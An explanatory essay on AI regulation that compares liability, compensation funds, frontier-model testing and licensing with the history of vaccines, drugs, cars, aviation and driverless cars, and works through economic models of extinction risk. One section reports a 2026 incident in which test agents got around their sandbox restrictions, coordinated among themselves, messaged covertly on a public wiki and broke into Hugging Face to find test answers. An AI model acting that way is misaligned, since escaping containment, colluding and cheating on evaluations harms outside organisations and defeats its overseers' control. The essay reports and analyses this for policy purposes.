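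Some supporters of liability also want legal duties that apply earlier in development. In a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, Mackenzie Arnold warned that courts might treat a model's unexpected abilities as unforeseeable and refuse to impose liability. Arnold recommended these earlier duties for harms that are difficult to remedy, such as those from uncontrolled models.

### The vaccine injury fund

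The United States has one well-tested way of accepting harm from a useful product while compensating the people harmed. In the early 1980s, parents sued the makers of the whooping cough vaccine, claiming it had caused brain damage. Two of the three American makers of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine left the market, and officials feared shortages. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which set up a compensation fund that opened in 1988.

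A tax on each vaccine dose, 75 cents for each disease it protects against, pays for the fund. An official table lists injuries and how soon after vaccination they must appear. A person whose case matches the table does not have to prove the vaccine caused the injury, and nobody has to prove the vaccine was defective or the maker was careless. The fund covers medical care and lost earnings, with up to $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death. It has paid out more than $5 billion. In return, the law protects vaccine makers from most lawsuits, including claims that they should have used a safer design.

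An AI fund could work in a similar way. A charge of $2 a month on 50 million subscriptions would raise $1.2 billion a year, enough to refund 60,000 people who had each lost $20,000. Carl would not have to find the swindler or identify the model. His refund would come from people who benefit from AI, which is close to Hansson's idea of a fair exchange of risks.

Deciding which claims to pay would be harder. The vaccine table draws on decades of medical research, and AI has nothing comparable. A fund for scams would also attract false claims. A flat charge gives a careless company no reason to improve, because it pays the same as a careful one. The government could raise the charge for companies whose models do more harm, but then it would again have to trace the harm to particular models.

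Vaccine makers get liability protection only for vaccines that the FDA has approved and continues to monitor, so the vaccine compensation fund is a poor model for AI companies that want immunity without a regulator.

Even with a regulator, a compensation fund protects victims only if it pays them. Congress put injuries from Covid vaccines under a separate programme, which generally gives people only a year to claim and does not let them appeal to a court. By mid-2025 it had received more than 13,000 Covid claims and paid a few dozen.

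## Whether small harms can be separated from catastrophes

A court or a fund can repay Carl's $20,000, but no payment can undo an epidemic. "Accept bounded risks, accept risks that we understand in exchange for the benefits," Altman told Politico, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, but he ruled out accepting "the really catastrophic risk". His argument works only if somebody can distinguish bounded risks from catastrophic ones before the harm happens, and can keep doing so as models improve.

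### Tests for frontier models, no licences below them

Altman would draw the line at frontier models, which outsiders would test. The makers of less capable models would need no licence. He set out an early version of this proposal in *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), written with Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. They wanted an international authority to inspect and audit AI projects above a high capability threshold, while companies and open-source projects below it could work without licences or audits. They thought the models of the time posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies.

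Altman has since turned against licences for frontier models too. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* reports that he told lawmakers the state should fund safety testing instead of making models wait for approval.

There is a sensible reason to exempt weaker models. A bookkeeping assistant that can't plan a serious cyberattack won't cause a catastrophe that way, even if many people use it to write fraudulent letters. The exemption also spares thousands of small companies the cost of testing, since only a handful can afford to train a frontier model. But a test achieves little unless failing it has consequences, and under Altman's approach the company still decides whether to release the model.

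### Amodei's aviation-style regulator

Amodei would give the government power over that decision. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared frontier models to cars, airliners and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design or run them badly.

Under his plan, an outside body would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research, which could bring on the other three sooner. If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release, but it could not use this power for any other purpose. The law would include protections against political favouritism. The testers could be officials, as in aviation, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Companies would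 also have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

Ordinary scams are not among the four dangers, so Altman and Amodei agree on more than they appear to. Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point, replying that the company's proposed rules would apply only to frontier models. The two men disagree about who makes the final decision when a test goes badly.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged that Amodei's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. By August, Amodei was answering that charge by saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, according to Fortune (2026). Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies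 with low revenue or small training budgets. This is a good answer for a start-up that builds products on other companies' models, but a less convincing one for a start-up that hopes to overtake Anthropic, because it would have to cross the threshold and pay for the tests.

A more serious objection comes from Amodei's own account of his change of mind. Until recently he supported only disclosure rules, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and laws written early would probably have missed them. He says Anthropic has had this problem several times with its voluntary safety policy, where requirements that matter little can take up most of the effort while some of the biggest risks are left out. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough to regulate. But aviation regulators have a century of crashes to learn from, and an airliner changes little in the years after they certify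 it.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Other researchers doubt that controlling models is the best protection. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, but slowly enough for people and institutions to adapt. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades too, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

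For catastrophic risks they recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents and recover from them, whichever model is involved. They give the example of phishing, in which fraudsters send messages to trick people into giving up passwords. A request for a persuasive email may not show a model whether a charity or a swindler will send it, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud in the messages that pass through its system. Restrictions on models can also fail all at once if a single dangerous model gets out, whereas a bank's own protections make it safer against every model.

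Narayanan and Kapoor also think that if governments impose drastic restrictions because they see AI as a potential superintelligence, and it turns out to be a normal technology, the restrictions would make its ordinary harms, such as inequality, much worse. Altman, who also talks about resilience, makes a similar objection to leaving AI with a single laboratory. But Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty about AI, which requires companies to reveal much about what goes wrong.

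Later in 2025 the pair published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon escapes human control. The two groups agreed that an AI able to match people at almost any task would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that transparency, auditing and incident reporting are worthwhile. So the best-known advocates of resilience support several of the duties Amodei proposes, but not the power to block a release, which he also proposes.

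### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, and most were to have no contact with each other. They found ways around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, mainly to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model it did not intend to release. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data.

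OpenAI let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, examine what had happened. They wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI and found that roughly 700 agents had coordinated with each other.

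More incidents came to light in the autumn. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that agents had also exchanged messages on a public site, and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. By 26 September the company had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026), and it was still searching about 50 petabytes of data for further cases. According to *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* (Geo News, 2026), the company admitted that some models "in retrospect, did not have the ideal restrictions applied".

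Most of these incidents seem to have done little damage. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) describes an outside investigation that counted 55 targeted websites, including those of the Mayo Clinic and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Most of the data the agents collected was already public. As of early October, the Hugging Face break-in was the worst case OpenAI had found, and nothing in the public record comes near California's threshold for a catastrophe.

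### Whether anyone understood the risk

Altman's bounded risks are both limited and understood. The break-ins of 2026 were limited, as far as anyone knows, but OpenAI did not understand them when they happened.

OpenAI knew about the general danger. Researchers had seen AI systems cheat on their tasks for at least a decade, and the company was running these tests to find out how well its models could hack. But it did not know what its own agents were doing. One team noticed some of the behaviour in late May. The managers who dealt with a related fault in early July did not grasp what it meant, and testing resumed. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own models four days later.

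One could reply that OpenAI had neglected precautions it already had. The tests ran without many of the safeguards on its public products. When the company later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal setup, the tendency to attack computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary precautions can keep AI under control. It supports Altman's argument less, because he asks people to accept risks that "we understand", and OpenAI understood this one only afterwards.

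The small amount of damage so far is weak evidence about the worst that could happen. If 100 independent incidents each had a 3% chance of turning into a catastrophe, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them did. So a hundred harmless incidents can't rule out a 3% risk per incident, which is high for a catastrophe. The real incidents are even less informative because many had the same causes and involved similar models.

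A break-in like this is best described as a near miss, where little goes wrong but the same failure could have done far more damage with a more capable model or a different target. Near misses don't clearly fit either of Altman's two categories. Aviation has long recognized them, and since 1976 American pilots have been able to report them confidentially to a system that NASA runs, so that others can learn from them before anyone dies.

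The break-in also shows a gap in rules that apply at release, because a regulator with power over releases may never see a model that a company keeps for research. American aviation rules cover test flights too, since an experimental aircraft needs a certificate before it takes off. Amodei's essay proposes requiring secure laboratories and prompt incident reports, but the power to block applies to deployment. OpenAI's request that California monitor models during development addresses the gap more directly.

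A bill from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley also focuses on release. It would make developers of advanced AI submit information to the Department of Energy before deployment, according to *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), published by Blumenthal's office. Blumenthal also complained of reports that OpenAI had restricted the independent investigation. If the reports are accurate, outsiders had to judge the size of the risk from evidence that the company had selected.

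Hawley opened his own investigation in September. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the incident was a warning about the risks of more capable AI (ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026)). Altman had already said in July that the industry might have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden around these new capability levels" (Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026)).

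### How long an exemption stays safe

How much time society has depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Once one matches a frontier model's abilities, the frontier company's safeguards no longer keep those abilities from people who would misuse them.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking (*Open-weight models*). Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

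The gap in general ability looks smaller. It averaged four months between January and May on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that the best open model in June was 3.4 months behind on a similar index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models.

These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 tests, found a lag of eight to ten months when the test data were private and only four to six when they were public. The lag may be shorter on public tests because developers can train their models on the questions, deliberately or not.

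Suppose a company finds in January that its new model is too good at hacking to release. Epoch's estimate implies that people could download an equally capable model by July or August. If the law covers only the most capable models at a given time, it might not cover the August model, because more capable models would exist by then. The August model would be as dangerous as the January one, and perhaps more so if it refused fewer harmful requests. GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model, refused none of the hazardous cyber and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

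A fixed threshold of computing power does not solve the problem, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, if training a model today takes twice California's threshold of 10^26 operations, training an equally capable one eight months from now would not exceed the threshold, and the new model would be exempt. Lawmakers could instead define the line by what a model can do. But then somebody would have to test models below the frontier, which is the burden Altman wants to spare their makers.

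Even a well-drawn line between small harms and catastrophes is hard to enforce once a model's weights are public, because a government can't recall every copy. After Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had nearly caught up. "Moot" seems too strong, because half a year's delay gives software companies time to find and repair many of the flaws that the next open-weight model would exploit.

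The time is useful only if the fixes reach users. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM 5.3, another open model, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

With biological weapons, a few months may help very little. Amodei notes that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders there, and the human body can't be updated like software. The first Covid vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency approval, which was a record but still longer than any of these estimates of the lag. If dangerous biological abilities spread to open models as quickly as hacking abilities have, an exemption that is tolerable for cyberattacks could be far too generous for epidemics.

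### How much risk of extinction growth could justify

No test can prove that a powerful model carries no catastrophic risk, so refusing such risk means keeping it below some threshold. Economists have tried to work out what that threshold should be. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighed faster growth against the chance that AI kills everyone. The ordinary cost-benefit calculation for a dangerous product treats the value of a life as fixed, but in Jones's model it rises as people get richer.

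In the simplest version, consumption per person grows at a rate *g* per year while society uses advanced AI, and each year of use carries a probability *δ* of ending humanity. After *T* years, consumption has grown by a factor of *e*^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity has survived is *e*^(−*δT*). Society chooses the *T* that maximizes expected welfare.

The decision depends on *v*(*c*), the value of a year of life at consumption level *c*, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6. Another year of AI brings extra growth of *g* and costs *δ* × *v*(*c*) in expected lost life. It is worth continuing while the gain is larger than the cost, and society should stop when

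*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*.

Suppose AI produces growth of 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Then *g*/*δ* is 10, and society should use AI until *v*, the value of a year of life, has risen from 6 to 10. If the risk is 2%, *g*/*δ* is 5, and society should not start using AI because *v* is already 6.

How long *v* takes to reach 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer. Economists describe this with a number, *γ*. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them when *γ* is 1, and cuts it to a quarter when *γ* is 2.

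Measure consumption so that today's level is 1. With *γ* at 1, *v* equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of *c*, so consumption has to rise 55-fold before *v* reaches 10. With *γ* at 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher. Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1% are:

| *γ* | Worth of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Years of AI use | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
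|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One half | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | One quarter | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | One eighth | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

A one-in-three chance of extinction looks acceptable only if people still value extra consumption highly when they are already very rich. Jones finds some implications of that assumption unappealing, and much of the economic literature uses values of *γ* above 1. With such values, consumption can improve a person's well-being only up to a limit. In a second version of the model, society faces the risk once, when it adopts AI. If *γ* is 2, the highest acceptable risk in this version is 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, and 7.1% even for infinite consumption.

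Even the lower figures are high by the standards of industrial safety. A 1% yearly risk of killing everyone is equivalent to about once in a century, whereas HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people is once in 5,000 years. Jones chose the 1% and 2% for illustration and says they are "completely made up", so a regulator can't use the model to decide whether to approve any real system.

The results also depend on wealth. Poor people gain more from extra consumption, so in the model they should be more willing to gamble than rich people. By that reasoning, the billionaires who run AI companies should be among the most cautious people in the debate.

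### If AI also prevents deaths

The acceptable risk is much higher if AI makes people live longer. Suppose it halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. The highest acceptable one-time risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% when *γ* is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when *γ* is 3. It rises this much because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does, and because Jones counts them in the same units as the lives at risk.

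This is the best support economics offers for Hoffman's and Andreessen's claim that delay costs lives. But it assumes that society must either take the whole risk now or give up the cures. In a world of 8 billion people, halving the death rate would save about 40 million lives a year. Half a percentage point of extinction risk also amounts to 40 million expected deaths. Leaving aside extra income and future generations, a year's delay would therefore prevent more expected deaths than it caused if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. No one knows whether a year of safety work could achieve that, but it would be much easier than removing the risk altogether.

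Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out spending money on safety or waiting until AI is less dangerous. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* extends the model to allow a pause. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, Houlden reported that pausing for some time was the best choice in some of the cases he examined.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is much worse because it also ends the human future, so they would accept less risk than he calculates. His model leaves out disasters that kill millions but leave most people alive, which are what California's law and Amodei's tests are mostly meant to prevent. He also assumes a single planner who weighs everyone's interests. In practice,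 several competing companies make the decision, and each can keep much of the profit while the whole world bears the risk.

Jones turned to spending in a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). If people value their own lives at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, which is more than a year's economic output per person in the United States. Jones concluded that in most of the cases he considered, it would be worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year (about $300 billion for the United States) on reducing the danger, even if future generations are given no weight.

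## Whether the benefits exceed the harms and depend on light regulation

Jones weighs economic growth against a catastrophe that has never happened. Altman's forecast of "orders of magnitude" more good than bad also covers everyday uses of AI, some of which researchers have begun to measure. The forecast is almost certainly right as a count of uses, because most people ask chatbots for information, advice or help with writing. It is harder to tell whether the good outweighs the harm by as much. The case for light regulation also requires showing that stricter rules would lose a large part of the benefit.

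### What AI is worth to its users

Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so sales figures are a poor measure of what chatbots are worth to them. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,900 American users. They asked each user whether they would give up all such tools for a month for one amount of money, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. The economists used the share who accepted each amount to estimate that the average user would want $124.50.

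They multiplied this by 115 million users and twelve months to get $172 billion a year for the United States. Economists call this consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen has since raised the estimate to $183 billion for July 2026, compared with $116 billion a year earlier. The recent increase came from new users, and the average value per user fell slightly after March.

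The median was only about $11 a month, so half of users would have given up AI for that much or less. But 12% refused even $500. The method counts each of them at $500, so they account for about $60 of the $124.50 average, or nearly half of the total value. The true total could be higher, since some of them might have refused $1,000 too. However, no one in the survey actually had to give up AI, and people don't always do what they say they would.

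People can also demand a high price to give something up because they fear being left behind. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues showed this for social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). American students wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok for a month while others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave. A student who uses a chatbot mainly because her classmates do might answer the same way. The survey also counts dependence as a benefit, since users who are emotionally attached to a chatbot will demand a lot to give it up.

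### Productivity, medicine and science

About half of the people in the survey used AI for work. Some of the resulting gain goes to employers and their customers, and economists look for it in productivity, the output an economy gets from its workers and equipment.

The best-known cautious forecast of AI's economic gain is by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review of the research, explains that he limits the gain to the share of the economy's tasks that AI can perform. He estimated that within ten years companies could profitably use AI for tasks worth about 4.6% of the economy, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%. Multiplying these gives a gain of 0.66%, or roughly $200 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. He based the savings on experiments with early chatbots. The agents of 2026 can do much longer tasks, so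 his forecast is probably too low.

Erik Brynjolfsson, who also led the consumer survey, thinks AI has already raised productivity. He estimated that American productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. The article cautions that the data are noisy and that spending on data centers may explain some of the growth, and it notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas had earlier found gains in particular workplaces but not in national statistics. He changed his mind in March 2026 after officials revised the figures.

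Studies of particular workplaces are more reliable, though they cover less. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained most. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, Rinehart's 2026 testimony to the Senate, listed similar research on software, legal analysis, writing and education. Nobody can simply add such results together, because a company may save its support staff time by using a chatbot that takes up more of its customers' time.

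Some of the best evidence of AI's benefits comes from medicine. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, doctors who used AI to read mammograms found 29% more cancers at screening and had 44% less reading to do. In the AI group, 1.55 women per 1,000 were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, against 1.76 in the other group, a 12% lower rate that could be due to chance. The software was a specialised product that had met Europe's rules for medical devices, so it is a poor example to use against regulation.

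The benefit to science is the hardest to value. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, has given researchers free predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Nobody can say now what one of those predictions will be worth if it leads to a drug in 2035. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* that much depends on this benefit, because an invention that speeds up research, as the microscope did, can keep raising growth for much longer than one like the light bulb, which raised productivity only until everybody had one.

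### What the harm statistics count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the bureau's first to count complaints of online crime involving AI. It counted 22,364, with losses of $893 million, out of about a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses overall. The average loss in the AI cases was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

These figures come from victims, who often can't tell whether a swindler used AI. The FBI thinks they may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Investment scams cost victims $8.6 billion, and the bureau could link only $632 million of that to AI. But the figures may also include losses that AI didn't cause, since a swindler who used AI to write his emails might have succeeded without it.

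Many victims never report fraud. To account for this, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, estimated that fraud cost Americans between $23.7 billion and $158.3 billion in 2023, depending on how often people with large losses don't report them. If AI's share of that was 4.3%, as in the FBI's complaints, AI-related fraud would cost between $1 billion and $6.8 billion a year.

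Users' estimated benefit of $172 billion is 193 times the losses that victims reported to the FBI and 25 times the highest of these estimates. The gap is therefore "orders of magnitude" in the first comparison but not quite in the second. In both, the benefits are much larger than the losses from fraud, which is evidence for his view. But fraud is only one of the harms, and the easiest to express in dollars.

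Incident databases cover more kinds of harm. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit group, collects news reports of harm or near-harm from AI. Stanford's *AI Index Report* (2025) counted 233 new incidents there in 2024, 56% more than the year before. The rise may reflect more harm, more use of AI or more interest from journalists. Incidents also vary in scale, so a count could treat one wrongful arrest and millions of sexualised images as one incident each. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, had produced about 3 million such images in eleven days.

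### Why no common total exists

The main estimates measure different things, and none of them was meant to be half of a single sum.

| Estimate | Amount | How researchers or officials obtained it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to American users | $172 billion a year | Survey offering payment to go without AI for a month | Harm to other people, companies' gains |
| Acemoglu's productivity forecast | 0.66% over ten years | Share of tasks affected, times cost saved | Most new products and discoveries |
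| Reported AI fraud | $893 million in 2025 | Complaints to the FBI | Unreported and unrecognised fraud |
| AI incidents | 233 in 2024 | News reports | Severity, and anything journalists missed |

Adding productivity gains to the money people would want for giving up AI would count some benefits twice. A freelance translator who finishes her work faster with AI raises the productivity figures, and she would also want more money to give up the tool. Neither measure counts the loss to a translator whose clients have switched to a chatbot. He bears that loss even though it might cancel out in a national total, since his lost income is partly his clients' gain.

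Many harms have no market price, such as the humiliation of a teenager whose classmates share a fake nude picture of her. Others cost money, but nobody adds up the amounts. Hugging Face had to investigate the agents' break-in and repair the damage, but that expense will not appear in the FBI's figures for fraud losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their study does not fully measure welfare because it omits side effects on others, such as digital addiction and the gain or loss of expertise.

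At the official value of $14.2 million per statistical life, about 12,000 deaths a year from AI would cancel the $172 billion benefit. Nothing in the lawsuits or databases suggests that AI now kills nearly that many Americans. But a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic that killed 1.2 million people would have the same expected cost, and nobody knows whether the real risk is higher or lower. Altman sets such risks aside, which makes his forecast easier to defend, but it doesn't apply to AI as a whole.

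The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Altman's, that AI's present benefits to users are probably much larger than its present measurable harms. How much society would lose from stricter rules is a separate question, and other industries have decades of experience with it.

### What the 1962 drug law cost

The best-known study of lost benefits, by the economist Sam Peltzman, examines a 1962 law that required drug companies to prove that a new medicine worked. Congress passed the law after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. From 1938 until then, companies only had to show that a new medicine was safe, and they could sell it if the FDA did not object in time.

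In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Peltzman used the size of the drug market before 1962 to predict how many new medicines companies would have introduced without the 1962 law. The number fell from about 40 a year in the decade before the law to about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s, and he blamed the law for nearly all of the drop. He found little sign in sales figures that doctors had wasted much money on useless drugs before 1962. He concluded that the law harmed patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines would have.

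Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had already fallen from its late-1950s peak before Congress acted, perhaps because companies had used up the easiest discoveries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested this explanation in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, where regulators had begun to review safety but did not yet demand the same proof that a drug worked. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the two countries would otherwise have followed the same path, the American rules explain a factor of two, and other causes explain the threefold fall that both countries shared.

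The drugs that disappeared may also have been less valuable than Peltzman assumed. When the FDA reviewed medicines it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Peltzman also measured only the cost of adding a requirement to prove effectiveness, since the law already required companies to submit evidence of safety. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had used the safety requirement to keep thalidomide off the American market.

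Peltzman was right that delay can kill people. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and approvals became much faster, though companies still had to run their trials. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the quicker access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while any additional unsafe drugs had led to the loss of at most 56,000. Much of the harm from delay came from a shortage of officials to read the results, and a government that wants to test AI models could have the same shortage.

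### Cars after 1966

American car makers can sell a new model without prior approval. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the government sets standards, companies certify that their cars meet them, and officials can order recalls. The first standards required seat belts, stronger windscreens and steering columns that collapse instead of impaling the driver.

Peltzman argued in 1975 that the law had saved no lives overall. He used accident records from 1947 to 1965 to predict later death rates, and found that the actual rates up to 1972 roughly matched his predictions. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more crashes. He attributed this to drivers taking more risks when they feel safer, which economists now call the Peltzman effect.

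If people generally used safer products more recklessly, requiring safeguards for AI would often be pointless. Later research has mostly found that this effect is small or absent. Robert Crandall and John Graham concluded in 1984 that riskier driving cancelled only part of the benefit of safer cars. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied state laws that required people to wear seat belts. They found that the belts saved lives, and they saw no clear sign that drivers who wore them had become more dangerous to others.

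The federal road safety agency estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technologies had saved about 613,000 lives since 1960. The agency was judging its own work, and the total includes some equipment that manufacturers installed before the law required it. But its method was more direct than Peltzman's, because analysts compared death rates in cars built shortly before and after each improvement. By 2001 the standards had added about $839 to the cost of an average car.

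Americans drove about three and a half times as many miles in 2023 as in 1966, while road deaths fell from about 51,000 to 41,000. Better roads, better hospitals and campaigns against drunk driving also helped reduce deaths, and the death rate per mile had been falling for decades before the 1966 safety law. Even so, the record is hard to reconcile with the view that safety rules destroy a useful technology.

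### Certified airliners

Aviation, the model for Amodei's regulator, is the most strictly regulated of the three industries, and certifying a new type of airliner usually takes years. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Meanwhile, the number of passengers worldwide rose from about 310 million in 1970 to about 4.5 billion in 2019.

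Strict certification clearly did not prevent enormous growth in aviation. It may even have helped, because few people would board an airliner they thought only its maker had checked. It is less certain that certification made flying safe, since engines and navigation also improved and airlines lose customers when their planes crash.

American makers of small aircraft, by contrast, delivered nearly 18,000 planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They mostly blamed lawsuits, and Congress responded in 1994 by barring many claims over older planes. This history is a problem for those who prefer liability to prior approval on the grounds that it hinders innovation less.

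Approval also works only if the regulator does the checking. The FAA let Boeing's own employees carry out much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that pilots barely knew about pushed the planes' noses down.

### RAND's case for releasing imperfect driverless cars

Driverless cars are the clearest test for AI because their safety can be compared with that of human drivers, and most serious crashes are recorded. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, compared releasing the cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Nobody knew how fast the cars would spread or improve, so Kalra and Groves tried 500 combinations of assumptions.

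Early release saved more lives in nearly all of them, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades. That answers Khosrowshahi's question about how much safer the machine must be, at least if saving lives is all that matters.

Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year and self-driving cars take over 5% of the driving. If those cars are 10% safer, they save 40,000 × 5% × 10% = 200 lives a year. That is worthwhile, but far short of hundreds of thousands. Most of the gain in the model comes later, because cars already on the road gather experience, improve and become more common. If a company can learn as much from simulations and supervised tests, far fewer people would die because of a delay. If a terrible early crash turns the public against the cars, releasing them too soon might lead to more deaths than it prevents.

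### Waymo's crash record

Waymo tested its cars for years with people behind the wheel, rather than releasing them at RAND's lower threshold of 10% better than human drivers and hoping to improve them. Its record since then is far beyond that threshold. In September 2026 Waymo reported on 270 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Compared with its estimate for human drivers in the same cities, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone, 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, and 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians.

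Waymo says it prevented 841 injury crashes. Together, that figure and the percentage imply that humans would have had about 1,025 such crashes over the same distance, while Waymo's cars had about 185. The count includes crashes that were someone else's fault. In an earlier paper covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo found the largest improvement at intersections, where injury crashes were down 96%.

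Outside evidence also suggests that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, which is useful because companies that grade their own products deserve some suspicion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, studied about 50 million miles. According to TechSpot, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, making Waymo's rate 68% lower. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) emphasised that the result was different in Austin. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reported that the institute called the data promising but narrow, and that a trade group for insurers wanted more information about the causes and costs of crashes before treating robots' miles differently from humans'.

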